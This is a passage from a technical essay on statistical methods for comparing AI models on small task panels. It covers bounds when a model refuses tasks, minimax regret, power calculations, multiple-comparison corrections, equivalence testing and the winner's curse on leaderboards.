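| At most 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.60 |
| Exactly 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 | just below 0 to 0.60 |

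A ceiling of 0.50 is enough to establish A's lead on the ten tasks, but it needs a justification. A's score of 0.50 there doesn't justify it by itself, since B did better than A on task 6. Under Manski's *law of decreasing credibility*, stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Printing several rows of such a table lets readers choose the strongest assumption they accept.

It is better to base a restriction on evidence than on intuition. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters follow up some of the people who didn't respond. Similarly, an AI evaluator could run a random sample of the refused tasks from an account that the filter doesn't block. If a model refused 40 tasks, results on a random 10 of them would be enough to compute an ordinary confidence interval for its average on all 40.

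Chen and colleagues narrow the bounds with additional measurements instead. For customers who didn't rate a service, a language model estimates how satisfied they were from their recorded conversations with it. Among customers with the same true satisfaction and the same recorded characteristics, the estimate must be unrelated to whether they left a rating, but it doesn't have to be accurate. In experiments based on real customer-service dialogues, these estimates narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

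For refused tasks, the extra measurement could be another model's result on the same task, but the condition would then be hard to defend. It requires A's results to be unrelated to B's refusals among tasks that B would pass, and the subject of a task can affect both. For example, many exploit tasks might be easy for A but refused by B.

### Choosing between models when the bounds include zero

Someone choosing between two systems can't always wait for the missing results. Dominitz and Manski favour *minimax regret*, one of several rules for choosing without probabilities. Regret is how much worse the chosen option turns out to be than the best one available, and the rule is to choose the option whose worst-case regret is smallest.

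With two systems, minimax regret can be calculated from the bounds on their difference alone. In the banking study with keyword search, choosing the typed-choice gate over the generative gate would lose at most 3.3 points of success, while the reverse choice could lose up to 10.0. Minimax regret therefore selects the typed-choice gate, if the goal is to complete those 60 tasks. The typed-choice gate also cost about a third of a cent less per episode on the tasks with complete cost records.

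## Conservative intervals and the power to find a difference

A buyer can use minimax regret to choose a model when the data don't show which one is better. A larger evaluation might show this, and the evaluator can estimate in advance how large it would need to be. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

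### What eight tasks can find

Suppose A's true lead is δ and the standard error of the estimated lead is s. Over many repeats of the experiment, the estimates form a bell curve centred on δ with a standard deviation of s. The usual 95% interval excludes zero when the estimate is more than 1.96s from zero. For 80% of the estimates to pass that mark, it has to lie at the 20th percentile of the curve, which is 0.84s below δ. Therefore

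δ = 1.96s + 0.84s = 2.80s

The paired standard error for A and B is 15.7 points, so the minimum detectable difference on the shared panel is 44 points. If A's true lead equals its observed lead of 25 points, a new experiment with eight tasks and four runs per task would detect it only about 36% of the time. With t multipliers, the power falls to about 28% and the minimum detectable difference rises to about 51 points.

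*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the same rule to two systems' answers to the same questions, and describes effects below the minimum detectable difference as "more often missed than found". This is slightly too pessimistic. An effect of 1.96s, which is 31 points here, has an even chance of detection, so a true lead between 31 and 44 points is found more often than missed. The paper also points out that the minimum detectable difference is specific to a comparison, not to a benchmark. Two systems that seldom disagree have a small standard error, so a small gap between them is easier to detect.

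### More tasks or more runs

Putting the variance formula into the rule and solving for the number of tasks gives

n = 7.85 × (σ_T² + σ_W²/k) / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For the difference between A and B, σ_T² is 0.139 and σ_W² is 0.229. With four runs per task, finding a true lead of 25 points takes 7.85 × 0.196 / 0.25² = 24.7, or 25 tasks.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed to find a 25-point lead | Total runs per model | Minimum detectable difference with eight tasks |
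|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 60 points |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 50 points |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 44 points |
| 16 | 20 | 320 | 39 points |
| no limit | 18 | no limit | 37 points |

With only eight tasks, no number of runs gives an 80% chance of finding a 25-point lead. If good tasks are plentiful, one run on each of 47 tasks gives the same chance of finding that lead as four runs on each of 25, with less than half the runs.

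An example from Miller shows the same trade-off. With 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers per question would lower it only to 6.6 points. Collecting the same 1,980 answers from 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2 points.

New tasks cost money too, since someone has to write them and check the grading. Let c be the cost of preparing one task, divided by the cost of running both models on it once. The number of runs per task that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is

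k = √(c × σ_W² / σ_T²)

For A and B, the best number of runs per task is about 4 if preparing a task costs ten times as much as a pair of runs, and about 13 if it costs a hundred times as much. If preparation is nearly free, one run per task is best.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) ran 36 code-editing tasks 13 times under each of two forms of feedback. For the model qwen3-coder, the two forms produced the same average share of correct runs in each of the three groups of short files. In the three groups of long files, the share was 23, 83 and 49 percentage points higher with the better form. Because the effect varied this much between groups of only six tasks each, running the same tasks more times would add little support to a claim about other files.

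The calculation is different for a claim about a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs of SWE-Bench-Verified per agent to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 runs to detect 1 point. These figures account only for variation between runs on the same 500 issues. If one agent's lead over another varied from issue to issue as much as A's lead over B does, even unlimited runs on 500 issues could not reliably detect a lead of less than 4.7 points on issues in general.

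Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, also use a fixed set of problems: 880 coding problems with five planned runs each. They want to estimate the average over those 4,400 runs, but their budget allows only 1,100. They run every problem once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two results for a problem rarely differ, the skipped runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much, so the interval can be narrower. Compared with choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, this gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The second runs mainly show how precise the score is. For a claim about new problems, it would be more useful to run new problems instead.

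These task counts for A and B rest on a normal approximation and on variances from only eight tasks. If the task differences were normally distributed, the data would be compatible with needing anywhere from 11 to 103 tasks, compared with the estimate of 25. Knopov and Shvai tested what happens when a small pilot determines the size of the main study, using 1,000 trained image classifiers and pilots of five per method. Two thirds of the pilots led to a main study that was too small, and the studies succeeded 60% to 66% of the time instead of the planned 80%.

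Replacing the pilot's variance with an upper 80% confidence limit raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs. Doing the same for A and B raises the number of tasks required from 25 to 46.

The 25-point target is itself unreliable because it comes from the same small sample. An evaluator should instead set the target at the smallest lead that would matter to a decision. For a 10-point lead, the formula gives 155 tasks with four runs each.

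### A panel of 84 tasks

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the minimum detectable difference of a real agent benchmark. The study tested 13 models on 84 core tasks in the game-building program Roblox Studio, with 16 attempts per task. One task is to make every light in a school start switched on.

The smallest difference that the paired comparison can detect with 80% power is 9.2 points for the median pair of models, and it ranges from 6.2 to 11.7 points across the 78 possible pairs. Without pairing, it is 18.3 points, and matching the paired comparison would require about four times as many tasks.

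More attempts would hardly help. In 55% of the combinations of model and task, the model passed or failed all 16 attempts, which leaves little run noise to remove. For a typical pair of models, unlimited attempts could lower the 9.2 points to about 8.4 at best.

The five leading models score between 50.6% and 51.7%. Detecting a true gap of 1.1 points between two of them would take roughly 5,900 tasks. Models with nearly equal averages can still differ widely on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash are 0.1 points apart overall, but their results differ significantly on 17 tasks, eight in favour of one model and nine in favour of the other. A buyer interested in a particular kind of work would learn more from the tasks relevant to it than from a larger panel with the same mix of tasks.

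Published detection limits can be too optimistic. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of music perception, gives minimum detectable differences of 30 points for 15 questions, 8 points for 150 and 2 points for 1,500. But each figure comes from a test on the scores of ten random subsets of that size. Someone who runs a single set of 15 questions has much less information, so they can't expect to detect a 30-point gap as reliably.

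### What each precaution costs

The earlier sections made the interval more conservative in several ways. The next table gives the number of tasks needed to find a true lead of 25 points with 80% power, at four runs per task, for a pair of models like A and B.

| Precaution | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Paired formula with normal multipliers | 25 |
| t multipliers | 27 |
| Redrawing runs after tasks | 28 |
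| Correction for all 78 pairs among 13 models | 57 |
| Worst-case filling when B refuses a fifth of the tasks | 210 |
| All of these together | about 550 |

The t multipliers reduce power by the equivalent of two tasks, but they correct an error. Redrawing runs reduces power by the equivalent of three tasks and has no benefit, except by accident on small panels, because it counts run noise twice.

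Correcting for many comparisons more than doubles the panel size needed. The *Bonferroni correction* limits the chance of even one false difference to 5% by dividing 5% by the number of comparisons, here 78, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.41. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/78, the next smallest with 0.05/77, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. In OpenGameEval, 34 of the 78 pairs differed significantly before Holm's correction and 15 after it.

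*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models on 100 cases. Correcting for all 666 pairs of models raises its minimum detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Bringing it back down to 0.28 with the correction in place would take about three times as many cases.

On very small panels, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. The smallest p-value of a sign-flip test with n untied tasks is 2/2ⁿ, so a panel with fewer than 12 untied tasks cannot meet the Bonferroni threshold for 78 pairs. A buyer who decided in advance to compare two particular models needs no correction, because that is a single comparison, but someone who picks the most striking pair from a leaderboard does.

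Worst-case filling reduces power far more than any other precaution because it shrinks the lead itself. If A passes half its runs on the refused tasks, a 25-point lead on the shared tasks becomes a 10-point lead on the full panel in the worst case, and detecting a 10-point lead takes far more data than detecting a 25-point lead.

More runs can't make up for this. If the ten tasks in the example were run without limit and the results stayed the same, the standard error of the low bound would fall only from 0.163 to 0.144. In a new experiment of the same kind, the t interval would have about a 9% chance of showing that A leads, and less than 1% after correction for 78 pairs. If B refused a third of the tasks instead of a fifth, the lowest possible lead would be exactly zero, and no number of tasks or runs could reliably show that A is better.

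An evaluator should therefore decide which precautions the claim requires before combining them. Worst-case filling, for example, is unnecessary if refusals count as failures.

### When a wide interval is not the safe choice

Wide intervals make false claims of superiority less likely. A company that switches models because of a lucky score pays for the switch and gains nothing, and a paper that reports a lucky improvement leads other researchers to waste time pursuing it. When the current choice is acceptable and the challenger must be shown to be better, missing a real improvement usually does less harm than claiming a false one, and the improvement can still be found later with more data.

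This protection leaves many comparisons unresolved. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public benchmarks with only part of their tasks and checked whether a cautious rule reached the same conclusions as the full set. On SWE-bench Lite, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong decisions within the target, but the rule left 56% of the comparisons unresolved, and 27% even with 95% of the tasks. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed only 15% of its tasks, whereas SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. D'Oro and colleagues' measure of regret does not count unresolved comparisons.

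An unresolved comparison is dangerous when someone reads it as evidence of no difference. Suppose A is the successor to B, the ten tasks are steps in a cyberattack, and the t interval for the increase in success rate runs from −0.12 to 0.62. A report of "no significant increase" would be correct, but it could lead a developer to keep safeguards designed for B even though the interval includes an increase of 60 percentage points. In this setting, a missed increase may do far more harm than a false alarm, and each statistical precaution that widens the interval makes a miss more likely.

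The interval is not at fault here. The test put the burden of proof on the wrong side, by assuming no increase until the data showed one. A safety evaluator can reverse this by asking how large an increase the data rule out, which calls for a one-sided limit. The 95% upper limit for A's lead is

0.25 + 1.89 × 0.157 = 0.55

so the panel rules out only increases of more than 55 points. If the developer had decided beforehand that an increase of 10 points would require new safeguards, this result would clearly not be good enough to go without them. Caution in the statistics and caution in the decision then work in the same direction, because a wider interval makes it harder to declare the model safe.

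Few panels are large enough to support such a claim. If two models have no true difference but vary from task to task as much as A and B do, showing with 80% power that the increase is below 10 points would take 122 tasks at four runs each. With fewer tasks, the safeguards would often stay in place for a model that didn't need them.

### Showing that two models are alike

Some claims need limits on both sides, for example that a cheaper version of a model performs as well as the original. *Equivalence testing* checks such claims against a margin chosen in advance, as in the Terminal-Bench example, usually with *two one-sided tests*. One tests whether we can rule out that A is better by more than the margin, the other whether we can rule out that it is worse by more than the margin, and both must succeed. At the 5% level, they both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside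 the margin.

Knopov and Shvai applied this to two methods of training an image model, with two trained models per method. The score was the AUROC, which measures how well a model tells unfamiliar images from familiar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The methods' average scores differed by 0.0056, less than the margin of 0.01, so the methods looked alike. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to 0.01.

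In a simulation based on these results, an experiment with two trained models per method had about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence, so failure was nearly certain from the start. Reaching 80% would take 12 models per method if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056. The figure of 12 is rough because it relies on a variance estimated from only two models per method. Halving the equivalence margin to 0.005 would raise the requirement from 12 to 45.

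Equivalence claims about compressed language models, which use less precise numbers to save memory, rarely come with such a test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims and found that none stated a margin in advance. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. But they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, and their scores were close only because the disagreements favoring one version nearly cancelled those favoring the other.

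Singh calculates that certifying equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems, but the true requirement is about 3,780. With 2,730 problems, the power is only 60%. Singh's formula adds 1.64 and 0.84, but when the versions are exactly equal, the estimate can be too high or too low to certify equivalence, so the second number should be 1.28, as in Knopov and Shvai's formula. The correction strengthens Singh's main point that 1,000 problems were too few.

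For models like A and B, showing equivalence within 10 points would take 169 tasks at four runs each if the models were truly equal. Missing results can make equivalence impossible to show, because the worst-case range is as wide as the share of results that are missing. If B refused a fifth of the tasks, that range would be as wide as the whole interval from −0.10 to 0.10, even before adding sampling error. Small panels also need a t interval here, because the percentile bootstrap's intervals are too short and make it too easy to conclude that the models are equivalent.

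A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie inside the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences of at most 4.8 points between the two languages for four models. The same models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. A reader who cares about a gap of 4 points should therefore check the margin before accepting the word "equivalent".

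Choosing the equivalence margin after seeing the data defeats its purpose, because any result passes as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of whether new versions of AI graders apply the same standards, handles this well. It had set no margins in advance, so it reports the smallest margin each result would have passed and uses it only to describe which differences the data exclude. One replication excluded only differences of 0.43 standard deviations or more, and the paper counts that result as inconclusive.

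### Picking the best of many models

Low power also distorts the differences an evaluator does find. With eight tasks and normal multipliers, A's estimated lead has to exceed 31 points to be significant. If its true lead is 25 points, every significant result in A's favour exaggerates that lead.

Choosing the highest score on a leaderboard has a similar effect, known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose five equally good models each run four times on ten tasks, with standard errors of 0.111 like A's. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average. Because the models share the same tasks, part of the error is common to all of them and doesn't affect which one scores highest. If each pair of models had the same correlation as A and B, 0.36, the best score would still be about 10 points too high on average. The ordinary interval for the winner doesn't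 allow for this, because it is calculated as if the model had been chosen before anyone saw the scores.

*SOTA or Luck?* estimates the excess with a modified bootstrap:

1. Draw m tasks with replacement, where m is smaller than the number of tasks N, and keep all models' results on each. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the top model's score on this draw and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
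4. Repeat several thousand times and average the results.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because smaller samples have more luck in them.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when several models are nearly tied. It treats small gaps in the observed scores as if they were real. In smaller draws, random variation is larger than these gaps, as it would be if the models were truly equal.

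On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading entries were tied at 79.2%, and the method lowers both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. At the 80% confidence level the paper uses for ranks, 13 of the 173 entries form a leading group whose members the benchmark can't tell apart. At 95%, the group grows to 24.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest corrections, 3.86 and 3.07 points, were for benchmarks with 50 tasks. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires about four times as many tasks.

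The paper tested the correction by splitting each benchmark in half 200 times. It ranked the models on one half and rescored the winner on the other. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average without the correction, and the average error was 0.73 points with it. An evaluator can likewise choose a model on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

Resampling tasks already includes the run noise of separately started attempts, so the paper's statement that its analysis leaves out the variation from generating new responses is only partly true. The analysis does leave out anything that affected a model's whole pass through the benchmark. It also can't correct for developers who submit many versions and publish only the best score.
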